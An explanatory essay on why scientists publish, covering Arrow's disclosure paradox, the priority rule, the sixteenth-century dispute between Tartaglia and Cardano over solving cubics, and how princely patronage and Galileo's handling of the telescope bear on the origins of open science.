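# Why Scientists Publish: Priority, Patronage and the Economics of Open Science

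## What is open science, and why does its existence need explaining?

In open science, researchers disclose their findings and methods to everyone, and their main reward is credit from fellow researchers. The term also refers to a modern campaign for free access to journals and data, but here it means the older institution, which includes a university physicist even if her papers are behind a paywall. Economic historian Paul David's *From Keeping 'Nature's Secrets' to the Institutionalization of 'Open Science'* (2001) dates its emergence to western Europe in the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, so it is fairly young.

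Economists find open science odd because research takes money and years, yet a discoverer who publishes gives the result to rivals for free. Keeping the result secret or selling it seems more sensible, and for most of European history that was the usual practice. To explain open science, we need to know who pays for research that anyone may use and what discoverers gain by publishing it.

### Why knowledge is hard to sell

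Knowledge differs from coal or bread in two ways. One person's use of it leaves as much for everybody else, and keeping other people from using it is costly. Economists call a good with both properties a public good. Thomas Jefferson illustrated the first property in 1813, when he compared an idea to a flame that can light a neighbour's taper without growing dimmer. David (2003) points out in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science” and the Balance between Private Property* that exclusion is costly partly because the mere news that something can be done is a step towards doing it. One history of the semiconductor industry estimates that perhaps twenty-five organisations could have made a transistor by the end of 1947 if they had known it was possible.

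That estimate comes from *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* (Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 1996), which denies that even written-down knowledge is a true public good, since patents, copyrights and secrecy can shut people out. The disagreement is mostly about whether "public good" requires exclusion to be impossible or only expensive, but it matters here because publication would need no explaining if discoverers could not keep their findings to themselves. They often can, at some expense, so publishing is a choice.

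The economist Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, imagined a metal that elaborate tests show can resist high heat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm spends £100,000 on the tests, and that ten firms, including this one, could each save £30,000 by using the metal. The finding is worth £300,000 to the ten together, three times what it cost, so somebody ought to run the tests. Yet if the firm keeps the result secret, it loses £70,000 overall and the other nine go on using worse metal. If it publishes, the other nine gain £270,000 between them, but the firm still loses at least £70,000, and it may lose more if all ten sell the same product and their lower costs push the price down.

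Arrow saw two obstacles to solving this problem by selling the result. The first is that any buyer can reproduce the information at little or no cost, so without legal protection the seller's monopoly may not outlast the first sale. The second, now known as the disclosure paradox, is that a buyer cannot tell what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has it without having paid. Buyers who aren't allowed to see the information first might base their offers on the average value of such information in the past. Suppose that one offer in five has proved genuine. Then a cautious buyer will pay at most £6,000 for a finding that would save him £30,000. Nine sales at that price bring in £54,000. With the firm's own saving, that makes £84,000, so the tests still lose £16,000, even if none of the buyers passes the secret on.

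Patents ease this problem because an owner with legal rights can disclose a discovery and still charge for its use. Arrow thought they solved only part of it. Another inventor who reads about the metal and then tests chemically related substances is also using the first finding and should in principle pay for it, as should anyone who builds on the second discovery. No patent office could trace all these uses. They are hardest to trace for basic research, which is useful only as an input to more research, and Arrow expected private firms to underinvest most there.

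Better enforcement would not remove the difficulty either. Once a finding exists, letting one more person use it costs almost nothing, so any real price excludes someone who could have benefited. But if the finding is free, nobody recovers the cost of the tests. Arrow concluded that the money would have to come from governments or other bodies not governed by profit and loss, and he observed that most basic research already took place outside industry. Such funding would cover the cost, but it doesn't explain why a researcher on a public salary would work hard or share the results.

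### The same work under two sets of rules

In the 1980s, the economist Partha Dasgupta and David took up the problem where Arrow had left it. *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* argues that the usual ways of telling science from technology (how general the knowledge is, how practical, who funds it) are inadequate. A university chemist and a company chemist may have the same training and use the same methods, but they differ in what they are supposed to do with a finding and what they get for it. Dasgupta and David call the two arrangements Science and Technology, but "open science" and "proprietary research" are less confusing names. Proprietary research is research whose results the owner keeps secret or protects by law in order to profit from them. A government weapons laboratory is funded by taxes, but it counts as proprietary because it keeps its findings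 secret.

| | Open science | Proprietary research |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Governments, foundations and universities that do not need the result to themselves | Firms, out of expected profits; governments, where they want exclusive use |
| What earns the reward | Being first with a finding that other researchers value | Having a result that brings in money or an advantage, whoever first had the idea |
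| When results come out | Soon after the finding is complete, along with the methods | Late, in part, or never, unless a patent or the product gives them away |
| Who checks them | Other researchers, rivals included | The owner's own staff, and in the end the market |

Barba Navaretti and colleagues, who restate the scheme, admit that it is a caricature. Many academics withhold unfinished work, and some companies publish a good deal. Still, the entries in each column depend on one another. A researcher who wants to build on someone else's result needs to know that it is right, and disclosure lets people with no stake in the result look for mistakes. A firm whose process works in its own factory doesn't need outside checking, and inviting it would mean sharing the profits.

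Disclosure also lets a finding reach people to whom the discoverer would never have thought to sell it. Azoulay (2024), in *Open Science as an Economic Institution*, describes the case of Thomas Brock, who in 1967 discovered a bacterium, *Thermus aquaticus*, in the hot water of Yellowstone National Park. A sample went to the American Type Culture Collection, which stores microbes. In 1983 Kary Mullis, at the company Cetus, conceived a way of copying DNA that needed an enzyme able to survive extreme changes of temperature, and Brock's bacterium contained one. Nobody in 1967 could have predicted who would want the bacterium or what they would pay for it.

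Cetus patented the copying method, so proprietary research is part of the story too. David argues that open science and proprietary research need each other in the long run, because open science adds to the stock of reliable knowledge but cannot fund itself from it, while proprietary research turns that knowledge into products but adds little to the shared stock. Barba Navaretti and colleagues add that teams pursuing the same kind of reward tend to choose projects that are too similar, so a society that keeps both kinds of reward gets a wider range of research. Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a New Economics of Science*, found no economic force that automatically maintains a sensible balance between the two.

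### Credit for whoever discloses first

On this account, researchers disclose their findings because of the priority rule, the convention that credit for a discovery goes to whoever disclosed it first. Credit means recognition by fellow researchers, which a scientist can use to gain jobs, pay, funding and honours.

Barba Navaretti and colleagues derive the priority rule from the limits on what a funder can observe. A funder can check that a scientist turns up at the laboratory, but not how hard she thinks. If a year's work produces nothing, the funder can't tell laziness from bad luck. Paying for effort would therefore invite scientists to slack and claim otherwise, so the reward has to depend on results. Other experts can judge a result only if they can see it, so a scientist must disclose it to be rewarded. The runner-up gets little or nothing, because once the winner has published, anybody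 can copy the answer and claim to have reached it independently. David gives a further reason. A second ton of coal is worth about as much as the first, but a second paper with the same finding adds only some reassurance that the first was right.

Suppose a university researcher discovers the heat-resistant metal but has no means of selling it, and credit for the discovery would be worth £40,000 to her over her career. If she keeps quiet, she gets none of it. If there is a 30 per cent chance that another team will publish the same result within the year, waiting a year costs her £12,000 in expected credit. She should publish now, even if she cares nothing for the progress of knowledge, and doing so also benefits everyone who could use the metal. In this sense, Dasgupta and David argue, disclosure is individually rational. She can claim the credit only by giving the finding away. Azoulay calls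 what she then owns a "thin" property right, because it brings no direct payment and no control over what others do with the result.

The argument depends on some conditions. Somebody else has already paid the £100,000 for the tests, she earns a salary whether she wins or not, and she has no better offer. If credit were her only income, she would carry the whole risk of the race, and few people without private means would enter. Universities provide the salary by paying for teaching, and Arrow described this pairing of teaching and research as "something of a lucky accident" from the economy's point of view. If a company would give her £60,000 for the secret, she would do better to sell it than to publish. She may also do better to withhold a partial result, since publishing it could help a rival win the larger prize, so the rule is better at encouraging scientists to publish finished discoveries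 than useful fragments.

Dasgupta and David judge that open science does rather well at increasing the stock of reliable knowledge, but that, in detail, the pursuit of priority wastes resources in many ways. Their favourable judgement comes from reasoning about incentives. They argue well that the parts of the system fit together, but this argument does not measure how much knowledge another arrangement would have produced.

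### What it is good for and how it arose

Everything so far explains what open science does, not how it came about. David makes this criticism of the kind of economics he helped to found. He uses the term "logical origins" for explanations that identify the purpose an institution serves today and then treat that purpose as its cause. Taken as history, such an explanation presupposes something like an informed and benevolent authority with a budget, which set up open science from scratch. No such authority existed in 1600. The explanation is also circular, because credit is worth having only where enough people already honour it and some paymaster rewards it. Before those habits existed, the first person to publish would have let others copy the work and got no promotion in return.

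That world was secretive. Medieval students of nature thought it right to keep powerful knowledge from the "vulgar multitude". Alchemists held to the same principle into the eighteenth century, well after open science had emerged alongside them. Merchants hid newly found trade routes because the routes were worth money. Craftsmen guarded their recipes even where no guild compelled them to. Slow, expensive communication would have limited the spread of findings in any case. According to *Distinguishing Different Kinds of Property* (2019), the law often backed the guilds' control of technical knowledge, although that control could frustrate governments that wanted the newest methods for building and warfare.

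David doubts, with good reason, that the new experimental and mathematical science of the seventeenth century became open because its methods required it. Corporate laboratories today use much the same methods as universities and keep their results to themselves. He looks instead to the courts of the period, where princes wanted famous clients and had trouble judging the mathematicians among them. Barba Navaretti and colleagues suggest that openness began with the monks who copied and checked ancient texts while the Church supported them. They contrast these monks with medieval Indian logicians, who depended on landed patrons and on pupils, shared little, and in some cases died without passing on whole systems of logic. They therefore associate aristocratic patronage with secrecy, whereas David thinks it helped to end secrecy. Both accounts could be right about their own cases, but if so,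 patronage alone doesn't explain openness, and the terms on which patrons paid must have mattered.

The choice between the two kinds of explanation matters in practice. David (2004), in *Understanding the emergence of 'open science' institutions*, calls open science a "fragile cultural legacy" of western Europe's history, which people could lose by changing the conditions that support it. If open science had instead arisen because sharing is useful, we could expect it to appear wherever people do science.

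Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue the aims that people intend. Some of it takes place inside frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models. The calculation for the heat-resistant metal applies there with little change. A method that makes a model follow its users' intentions more reliably is costly to find and, once published, as useful to a competitor as to the company that paid for it. The competitor cannot judge the method without seeing it. The researcher who found it may well want the credit, but the company that pays her competes with the firms that would read the paper.

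## What was a secret worth to a sixteenth-century mathematician?

Sixteenth-century Italian mathematicians kept secrets as carefully as alchemists did. One secret was a rule for solving cubic equations, in which the highest power of the unknown is its cube. Scipione del Ferro found it by about 1515 and told a few people. Niccolò Tartaglia rediscovered it in 1535 and told Girolamo Cardano, who promised to keep it quiet and then printed it in 1545. The quarrel that followed produced a book and twelve pamphlets, so we know a good deal about what the rule was worth to each side, although much of the story comes from Tartaglia, who had a grievance.

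### Contests as a livelihood

Sixteenth-century mathematicians challenged each other to public contests. Each set the other a list of problems, usually for a stake, and custom forbade setting a problem one could not solve oneself. The loser could expect his pupils to leave, while cities invited the winner to lecture (Nordgaard, 1938, *Sidelights on the Cardan-Tartaglia Controversy*). Winners could also gain university chairs, higher salaries and paid commissions (History News Network, *A Mathematical Duel in 16th Century Venice (Excerpt)*). Even an established lecturer's reappointment and pay depended on how he did in such contests (Katscher, 2006, *Who Is Tartaglia Really?*).

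Suppose, with invented figures, that winning a contest is worth 100 ducats in fees and that two equally good mathematicians each have an even chance. If only one of them has a certain method, his chance might rise to 90 per cent, so the method is worth 40 ducats to him in each contest. His rival loses the same amount. Once both know the method, their chances are even again and neither gains fees from it, although each can now solve more equations than before.

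Del Ferro, who lectured at Bologna from 1496 to 1526, could solve equations of the form x³ + px = q, where p and q are positive. (Mathematicians did not yet accept negative numbers, so they treated x³ = px + q as a different problem.) Luca Pacioli, the author of a leading textbook, had suggested in 1494 that no solution might be possible. Sources date del Ferro's solution to either around 1505 or around 1515. None of his writings survives, as Masotti notes in *Ferro (or Ferreo, Dal Ferro, Del Ferro), Scipione*, so the usual explanation of his silence, that he was saving the rule for contests, is a guess based on the customs of his time. He told the rule to his pupil Antonio Maria Fior. His son-in-law and successor, Annibale della Nave, inherited a notebook containing it. The traditional story that he told only Fior, on his deathbed, is exaggerated according to *Roots of polynomials of degrees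 3 and 4* (2010).

Tartaglia was a self-taught teacher of arithmetic from a poor family in Brescia. By his own account, he told an acquaintance in 1530 that he had a general rule for another type of cubic, x³ + bx² = d, and meant to keep it secret. According to *Roots of polynomials of degrees 3 and 4*, however, he could solve only special cases. When a method is secret, other people can't easily tell whether a claim about it is honest or exaggerated. Nordgaard says that Fior took Tartaglia for an impostor and challenged him.

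Each man set the other thirty problems, and all of Fior's required solving equations of the form x³ + px = q. Tartaglia wrote that he gave the contest little thought until he heard that a great master had taught Fior the solution thirty years earlier. He then found the rule himself, on 12 February 1535 by most accounts. This fits well with David's point that knowing something can be done is a step towards doing it. Fior could profit from his secret only by using it, which revealed to his opponent that there was a solution to find.

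Tartaglia reported that he solved all thirty problems in two hours, that Fior solved none of his, and that he waived the stake of a dinner for each unsolved problem. His dates are not quite consistent. Nordgaard treats 22 February as the deadline for solutions, but History News Network says the two men left their problems with a notary that day and allowed forty or fifty days for the answers. If the later deadline is right, Tartaglia had the rule before he received Fior's problems.

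### Solving x³ + 6x = 20

Cardano's book, the *Ars Magna* ("The Great Art"), explains the rule with this equation. The chapter is available in English in David Eugene Smith's *Source Book in Mathematics*. Cardano reasoned about solid cubes, but modern algebra is quicker. The trick is to look for two numbers, u and v, whose difference is x. Multiplying out gives

(u − v)³ = u³ − v³ − 3uv(u − v).

Writing x for u − v and moving the last term to the left gives

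x³ + 3uv·x = u³ − v³.

This has the same form as Cardano's equation, and it matches exactly if 3uv = 6 and u³ − v³ = 20. So uv must be 2, which makes the product of the two cubes 8. We need two numbers that differ by 20 and have a product of 8. If the smaller is V, then V(V + 20) = 8. That is only a quadratic equation, which mathematicians had long known how to solve. Its positive solution is V = √108 − 10, or about 0.392, so the larger number is √108 + 10, or about 20.392. Their cube roots are about 0.732 and 2.732, which differ by 2. Putting 2 into the equation gives 8 + 12 = 20.

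Someone who only wants answers can skip the reasoning:

1. Cube a third of the 6, which gives 8.
2. Square half of the 20, which gives 100.
3. Add the two and take the square root, which gives √108.
4. Add 10 to this for one number, and subtract 10 from it for another.
5. Take the cube root of each and subtract the smaller from the larger.

In one of Fior's problems, a man sells a sapphire for 500 ducats and makes a profit equal to the cube root of what he paid. The profit x satisfies x³ + x = 500, and the same five steps give about 7.9 ducats. Solving thirty such problems in two hours leaves four minutes for each, which is believable if Tartaglia left his answers as roots.

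Cardano did leave his solution in that form, as the cube root of √108 + 10 minus the cube root of √108 − 10, and didn't say that this equals 2. An answer written that way reveals much of the method, because a reader can see that 10 is half of 20 and may notice that 108 is 100 plus 8. When Cardano later asked for the thirty problems with their solutions, Tartaglia refused, saying that a single solved case would reveal the rule. MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan* translates the exchange. Tartaglia had run into the disclosure paradox four centuries before Arrow described it. His victory over Fior helped, because it persuaded people that he had a rule without revealing it.

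### The promise in Milan

Cardano was a qualified physician in Milan who had been teaching mathematics for a living and was preparing a book on arithmetic. In January 1539 he sent a bookseller to Tartaglia with an offer to print the rule under Tartaglia's name or, if Tartaglia preferred, to keep it secret. Tartaglia replied that he would publish it in a book of his own. Cardano tried insults in February, then flattery in March, when he invited Tartaglia to Milan to meet the Marquis del Vasto, a generous patron. Tartaglia went, unwillingly by his own account, for fear of offending the marquis, who turned out to be away.

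Tartaglia later printed the conversation that he said took place at Cardano's house on 25 March. In it he explains that the rule would help solve many other equations, which he has had no time to study because he is translating Euclid. He says that if he shows it to a man as able as Cardano, Cardano will find the other solutions and publish them as his own. Economists would call the rule an intermediate result, a publishable step towards a larger discovery. In Tartaglia's account, Cardano then swears on the Gospels never to publish the rule and promises to write it down only in cipher. Tartaglia gave him the rule as a poem of twenty-five lines, without a proof.

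Tartaglia is the only source for the wording of this oath. *Complex and Unpredictable Cardano* (2008) repeats a common claim that Cardano's pupil Ludovico Ferrari, who was in the house, swore that there had been no oath. Rothman (2013), in *Cardano v Tartaglia*, looked for this denial in the pamphlet usually cited for it, had a colleague check the full Latin text, and did not find it. In the pamphlet, Ferrari confirms that Cardano got the rule from Tartaglia at this meeting, and mocks Tartaglia for wanting to keep it to himself. Cardano never disputed the oath either. He probably did promise something, but the terms are less certain. *Roots of polynomials of degrees 3 and 4* describes a promise to keep the rule secret until Tartaglia had published it, which is much weaker than a promise never to publish it.

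Tartaglia soon regretted telling Cardano his method for solving cubic equations. By August Cardano had noticed that for some equations, such as x³ = 9x + 10, the method leads to square roots of negative numbers, and he wrote to ask what to do. Tartaglia apparently did not know. He replied that Cardano was going about it the wrong way, and in a note to himself he considered changing the information Cardano had in order to mislead him.

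### Into print

Cardano and Ferrari went much further with the rule than Tartaglia had. Cardano seems to have been the first to turn cubics that contain x² into cubics that don't, which let him deal with all thirteen types then distinguished. In 1541 Ferrari solved equations containing x⁴ by reducing them to cubics. Neither advance was much use to a reader who could not solve the simpler cubics, so Cardano's promise now stood in the way of publishing their own discoveries as well.

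In Bologna, della Nave showed Cardano and Ferrari del Ferro's notebook, and Cardano no longer felt bound by his promise. Most histories date this to 1542, though Rothman has them learning of del Ferro's priority in 1543. Our evidence for the visit comes from Ferrari, who mentioned it in print in 1547 and pointed out that della Nave was alive and could confirm it. Nordgaard is not convinced, because the *Ars Magna* doesn't mention the notebook. There is some independent evidence that del Ferro had the rule. Masotti describes a manuscript that sets it out as del Ferro's, by way of a later Bologna lecturer named Bolognetti, and it agrees with Tartaglia's. MacTutor's *Scipione del Ferro* gives the manuscript's example as 3x³ + 18x = 60, which is Cardano's equation multiplied by three. Cardano may have borrowed his example from del Ferro's papers, but Bolognetti was lecturing between 1554 and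 1568, so whoever wrote the manuscript could also have borrowed from Cardano.

In the *Ars Magna*, published in Nuremberg in 1545, Cardano wrote that del Ferro had discovered the rule about thirty years earlier and taught it to Fior, and that Tartaglia had found it again because of his contest with Fior. Tartaglia had then given Cardano the rule on request but held back the proof, which Cardano worked out himself with great difficulty.

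Tartaglia replied in 1546 with a book, the *Quesiti et inventioni diverse* ("Various Questions and Inventions"), containing his research on cubics, the letters, the conversation in Milan and a number of insults. Ferrari answered for his teacher in February 1547 with a printed challenge sent to about fifty mathematicians. Tartaglia had a thousand copies of his reply printed. By July 1548 the two men had published six pamphlets each and set each other thirty-one problems. Tartaglia wanted to face Cardano, not a pupil, and he wanted a written contest, perhaps because an old sword wound had damaged his speech. He also asked whether copies of the *Quesiti* could count towards his share of the stake.

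Tartaglia eventually agreed to debate Ferrari in a Milan church on 10 August 1548, with the governor of Milan as judge. The only account is Tartaglia's own, written years afterwards. He says that a crowd of Ferrari's friends interrupted him and then let Ferrari talk until supper. He left before a second day of debate. *Roots of polynomials of degrees 3 and 4* says that Ferrari clearly won, but Jayawardene (2008), in *Ferrari, Ludovico*, says only that he was probably declared the winner, which is as much as the evidence allows. Ferrari then received job offers, including one from the Emperor Charles V, who wanted a tutor for his son.

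Tartaglia was lecturing on Euclid in Brescia at the time, and his employers there later refused to pay him. Rothman points out that no document connects their refusal to the defeat, and that Tartaglia went on lecturing there for another year.

### Was he right to keep it?

Secrecy was arguably the sensible policy. Tartaglia won his most famous contest with a method he had kept secret, and he lost control of it after telling one person. He had no way to register his claim without giving the method away, because the devices scientists later used for this were not yet customary. He could prove that he had a rule by winning contests, but that did not stop someone else from printing it first.

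The rule brought Tartaglia more fame than money. We know of only one contest in which it clearly helped him, in 1535, and he turned down the winnings. Edition Open Sources' *The Author* notes that he continued to teach arithmetic in Venice despite his growing fame. He died there in 1557, still poor.

Tartaglia's own explanation was about credit. He told Cardano's bookseller in 1539 that he meant to publish, and in 1541 he promised an English pupil, Richard Wentworth, that he would print the rule once his editions of Euclid and Archimedes were finished. Rothman takes these statements as evidence against the common view that Tartaglia wanted to hide his discovery for ever. Cardano must have thought that credit in print was worth something too, or he would not have offered it in exchange for the rule. I find this reading persuasive as far as it goes, but credit was evidently not enough to make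 Tartaglia hurry, since he had ten years in which to publish. MacTutor's *Niccoló Tartaglia and how to solve Cubic Equations* suggests that he waited because he could not yet solve the cubics containing x², or the cases that lead to roots of negative numbers. If so, he did intend to publish the rule, but kept it secret so that he could publish something bigger later.

Under the modern priority rule, the discovery would also have been Cardano's, but he credited del Ferro, who had never published it. Later mathematicians still called the result Cardano's formula, which Masotti considers a mistake because Cardano was only the first to publish it.

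We can't infer from one dispute how often mathematicians benefited from secrecy. We know about this secret because it came out and the people involved fought over it in print, whereas a mathematician who successfully kept a method to himself would have left historians nothing to find. Nordgaard thinks many discoveries must have been lost this way, but nobody can count them. The delay caused by secrecy is easier to see in this case. The rule was kept private for some thirty years, yet within about six years of learning it, Cardano and Ferrari had extended it to every type of cubic and to equations of the fourth degree.

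We also cannot say how much Cardano gained from printing the *Ars Magna*. Rothman judges that it became the most important mathematical book of the century, but Cardano was also a celebrated physician and astrologer, and his later prosperity owed much to his medical practice and his other books. His work outside mathematics may help explain why he was willing to print the rule. By 1547 he held a lectureship in medicine at Pavia and could leave the contests to Ferrari, while Tartaglia still made his living teaching mathematics.

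## Why did princes pay for discoveries to be shown to the world?

Cardano got Tartaglia to Milan in 1539 by offering to introduce him to a marquis. A nobleman's support could free a mathematician from relying on contests and pupils, and over the next century courts paid many of the people who developed the new science. David bases his explanation of open science on this patronage. Princes could not judge mathematicians themselves, so they relied on other mathematicians, who could judge only work they had seen. Europe also had many princes, so a client with a good reputation could play one off against another.

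### Useful and ornamental services

Rulers had plenty of practical work for learned men, such as strengthening defences, draining land and improving transport. They also wanted to be admired, and poets, painters, architects and astronomers made a court look magnificent, which Renaissance rulers used to reinforce their claim to authority. David calls the practical motives utilitarian and the wish for admiration ornamental, though he thinks the ornamental motives were just as calculating.

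Princes supported scholars both for useful knowledge and for prestige, and these motives have opposite effects on secrecy. A duke with a better way of aiming cannon loses his advantage once his neighbours learn it, but his astronomer's discovery brings him prestige only once they hear about it. The client's fame adds to the patron's, so the patron wants the client to publish. This prestige also depends on what other courts have, so an astronomer does less for a duke's standing if a neighbouring duke employs a more famous one.

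Arrow commented on *The Historical Origins of 'Open Science'* (David 2008), the long version of this argument, and Alvin Roth's blog post *market for science* (2008) quotes much of his comment. Arrow accepts that rulers knew science could be useful, but calls its "sheer display value" an additional and powerful motive. He considers the thesis "amply documented", which is fair for the claim that rulers wanted prestige, but other parts of the argument have less evidence.

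### Who could judge a mathematician?

A prince who could judge a painter by looking at a painting could not judge a mathematician from a page of algebra. David thinks that patrons had never before known so much less than their clients, and that the new mathematics helped charlatans. A patron who backed a charlatan would look foolish, and one who backed a heretic could expect worse. But rulers could not easily avoid mathematicians, because they needed them for surveying, gunnery and even the machinery for public spectacles.

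Most patrons kept out of scientific disputes and left the experts to vouch for one another. From the middle of the sixteenth century, mathematicians wrote to each other about new results, published puzzles, announced prizes and held open contests. In David's view, these practices gave patrons the references they needed. Experts couldn't vouch for work they hadn't seen, so a client who wanted references had to disclose some of his work.

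A patron's need for expert advice explains why a client would show his results, but it doesn't explain as well why he would tell his rivals how to repeat them. In a contest like the one Tartaglia won, the judges can compare answers without learning how anyone got them. Arrow says patrons needed science to circulate openly so that experts could criticise it and other people could admire it, though admirers need to know much less than critics.

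If fear of fraud mattered as much as David suggests, there should be stories of princes who backed a false mathematician. Club Troppo's *The origins of open science* (2008) reports that a search of David's long paper for the word "hoax" found nothing. A word search proves little, and the blog's example, an invented competitor for the longitude prize of 1714, comes a century too late. But David's 2001 paper also mentions charlatans only in general terms and names no prince who fell for one. His case would be much stronger if historians could show that patrons consulted more experts after being deceived.

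### Two princes and one astronomer

Few patrons paid enough, or reliably enough, for a scientist to depend on one alone, so many scientists looked for several. Economists use the term common agency when one person serves several employers or patrons who compete for the same services. David takes the theory from economists Avinash Dixit and Lars Stole. He gives no figures, so the small example that follows uses invented ones.

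Suppose an astronomer can work ten months a year and can always earn 10 ducats a month by teaching. His first five months of work are worth 40 ducats each to a prince, because they produce the most striking discoveries, and the next five are worth 20 each. If only one prince is within reach, that prince can offer slightly more than 10 ducats a month for all ten months. The astronomer has no better option, so he accepts and earns about 100 ducats for work worth 300 to the prince.

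Now a second prince appears, with the same tastes. If the first still offers 10 ducats a month, the second can offer 11 and take all ten months. Each would gain by outbidding the other until the price reaches 20, the most either would pay for a sixth month. The astronomer then spends five months on each prince and earns 200 ducats. The price has risen because the princes are competing for the same ten months, not because either has become more generous.

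This depends on the two services being substitutes. Suppose instead that both princes own land along the same river and want a survey that will help prevent floods. Each benefits from whatever the other pays for. Neither needs to outbid the other, and each would prefer the other to pay.

| | Pay per month | Astronomer's income |
|---|---|---|
| One prince | 10 ducats | 100 ducats |
| Two princes, each wanting his own discoveries | 20 ducats | 200 ducats |
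| Two princes who would share one flood survey | 10 ducats | 100 ducats |

In the real theory, the patrons also lack information. Suppose the lone prince thinks it equally likely that the astronomer would work for 10 ducats or would refuse anything below 16. Offering 10 gives the prince an even chance of gaining 200 ducats, worth 100 on average. Offering 16 gives him a certain gain of 140, so he offers 16. An astronomer who would have accepted 10 then earns an extra 60 ducats a year because the prince doesn't know his price, which economists call an information rent. If two princes bid the price up to 20, the astronomer's extra income rises to 100. David relies on Stole's more general result that clients usually keep more when their services to different patrons are substitutes.

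In Dixit's model, patrons offer only weak rewards for exclusive service because each knows that the client may use the patron's money to please somebody else. The client then has a strong reason to make his name known as widely as possible, and publishing is a good way to do it.

Even so, common agency explains the pay better than it explains the openness, since two princes could equally well bid for a secret. According to David, the bidding led to good terms, which drew people into the new sciences and gave them more control over their own work. The openness must have come from the patrons' wish for display and their need for references.

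David traces the rivalry between courts to feudalism, which had left power in western Europe divided among many rulers. In one sentence of the 2001 paper, he contrasts this with imperial China, which had a single political system. He says people there had the talent for science but did not make open science an institution. China differed from Europe in many other ways, so the comparison can illustrate the theory but not test it. If Barba Navaretti and colleagues are right that landowners in medieval India supported secretive logicians, then having several patrons was not enough to produce open science.

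### Galileo changes patrons

Until 1606, Galileo Galilei earned 1,600 lire a year teaching mathematics at the university in Padua, in the Venetian Republic. He more than tripled this income with private lessons and a student boarding house, according to Biagioli's *Galileo's Instruments of Credit*. In 1604 his twenty lodgers paid him about 7,500 lire. He also sold a calculating instrument called the geometrical compass, and in 1606 he printed sixty copies of its manual, which did not explain how to make the compass. This business could only grow so far, because the more compasses he sold, the more lessons he had to give, whereas a court would pay him to think and write.

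In the summer of 1609 Galileo heard about a Dutch device for seeing at a distance and soon built better ones. That August a foreign craftsman offered the Venetian Senate a weak telescope for 1,000 ducats, on condition that officials could look through it but not inside it. The Senate's adviser objected only to the price. Galileo then presented the Senate with a stronger instrument, stressed its military uses, and got tenure and a rise. Biagioli, in *Replication or Monopoly*, argues that this deal obliged Galileo to keep secret how he made the telescope. Sending one to another state might have counted as treason.

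On 7 January 1610 Galileo saw three small stars in a line beside Jupiter. Over the next few nights they changed sides, and by 11 January he had decided that they were planets. He found a fourth on 13 January. Jupiter's moons had no military use, but they could be named after a family, and only one. Galileo chose the Medici, who ruled Florence. Cabinet's *Sidereus Nuncius, 1610* translates the title page of his *Sidereus Nuncius* ("Sidereal Messenger"), which offers to display great sights "to the gaze of everyone" and announces the Medicean Stars.

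Before *Sidereus Nuncius* came out in March 1610, Galileo worried that someone would publish the discovery first. Biagioli says in *Proprietary Discovery* that he did not even tell the Medici that the stars he was naming after them orbited Jupiter. He asked their secretary to guard his letters like diplomatic papers, and he gave the printer the section on the moons last.

About 40 per cent of Galileo's book records the positions of the moons on forty-four almost consecutive nights, with more than sixty diagrams. This was good evidence that the moons were real, because a flaw in a lens would not move in a regular way from night to night. But the book contains almost nothing about how to build a telescope that would show them. It leaves out the type of glass, the size and focal length of the lenses, and how he ground them. Galileo promised another book on the telescope but never published it.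 On Biagioli's reading, Galileo worried less about disbelief than about able astronomers confirming his results too easily and making the next discovery themselves.

According to an early letter translated in Galilei, Galilei and Allan-Olney's *The Private Life of Galileo*, all philosophers and mathematicians were to receive the book, while the grand duke would get it "together with an excellent telescope". Galileo mostly kept to this plan. He sent telescopes to princes and cardinals, who could speak well of him and would not compete with him. David notes that Galileo also urged Grand Duke Cosimo II to give telescopes to other rulers so that they could admire the Medicean Stars.

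Galileo gave no telescope to his most important supporter, Johannes Kepler, mathematician to the emperor in Prague. Kepler endorsed the discoveries in a long letter of 19 April and quickly had it printed, although none of the telescopes he could use was good enough to show the moons. It was the only strong endorsement Galileo received from a well-known astronomer before the Medici appointed him, and it eased some of the grand duke's fears that his family name was attached to a trick of the lens. In August Kepler begged for a telescope. Galileo replied on 19 August, in a letter partly reproduced in Famous Trials' *August 19, 1610*. He thanked Kepler as "the first and almost the only person" to believe the claims, but explained that his best telescope was now in the grand duke's gallery and that he had taken his lens-grinding machine apart for the move to Florence. Kepler eventually saw the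 moons through a telescope that Galileo had sent to the Elector of Cologne.

By then Galileo had been rewarded with the post of philosopher and mathematician to the grand duke, which he had received in July and which carried no heavy teaching duties. The astronomer Giovanni Magini put Galileo's pay at 1,200 scudi for life, after 1,000 florins from the Venetians, and added that he himself was the better man. Magini was a jealous rival, and his figures are in different currencies, so they do not show how much Galileo gained by moving.

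Some of this fits David's theory very well. Within a year, Galileo kept the telescope's workings from everyone but the Venetians, who paid for a useful instrument, and then published his discoveries for the Medici, who stood to gain from a spectacle. He also used the telescope, for which Venice had rewarded him, to win over the Medici, which is the kind of behavior Dixit's patrons fear. But there is no sign that Venice and Florence bid against each other for him, as the princes in the example do.

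The argument about expert references is less convincing, because the Medici cared what a famous astronomer thought but did not wait for astronomers to check Galileo's claim. When they appointed him, Kepler had not seen Jupiter's moons. Antonio Santini, a Venetian merchant with no background in optics, had seen them through a telescope he made himself, but the Jesuit astronomers in Rome did not confirm them until 17 December. The grand duke had looked for himself at Easter, when Galileo brought a telescope to court. On his way home, Galileo spent two nights observing in Bologna with Magini and his assistant Martin Horky, but failed to convince them. Biagioli concludes that Galileo owed disclosure to whoever paid him, and his colleagues didn't pay him. Galileo told the grand duke's secretary that he wished to show his way of making telescopes only to a craftsman of the grand duke's.

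Holding back gave Galileo a head start of a few months, which was all he needed. Before the end of 1610 he was the first to notice Saturn's strange appearance and the phases of Venus, and he announced both as anagrams. But Santini needed only two months after the book came out to build a good enough telescope, and by the end of the year the Jesuits had one that magnified thirty-four times.

Wilding (2007), in a review of *Galileo’s Instruments of Credit*, warns against drawing too sharp a contrast between Padua and Florence. Galileo had served the Medici before 1610, and his Paduan friends remained useful to him for life. Wilding also points out that letters survive mainly because people were far apart. Galileo must have won over many people in conversation, which left fewer traces.

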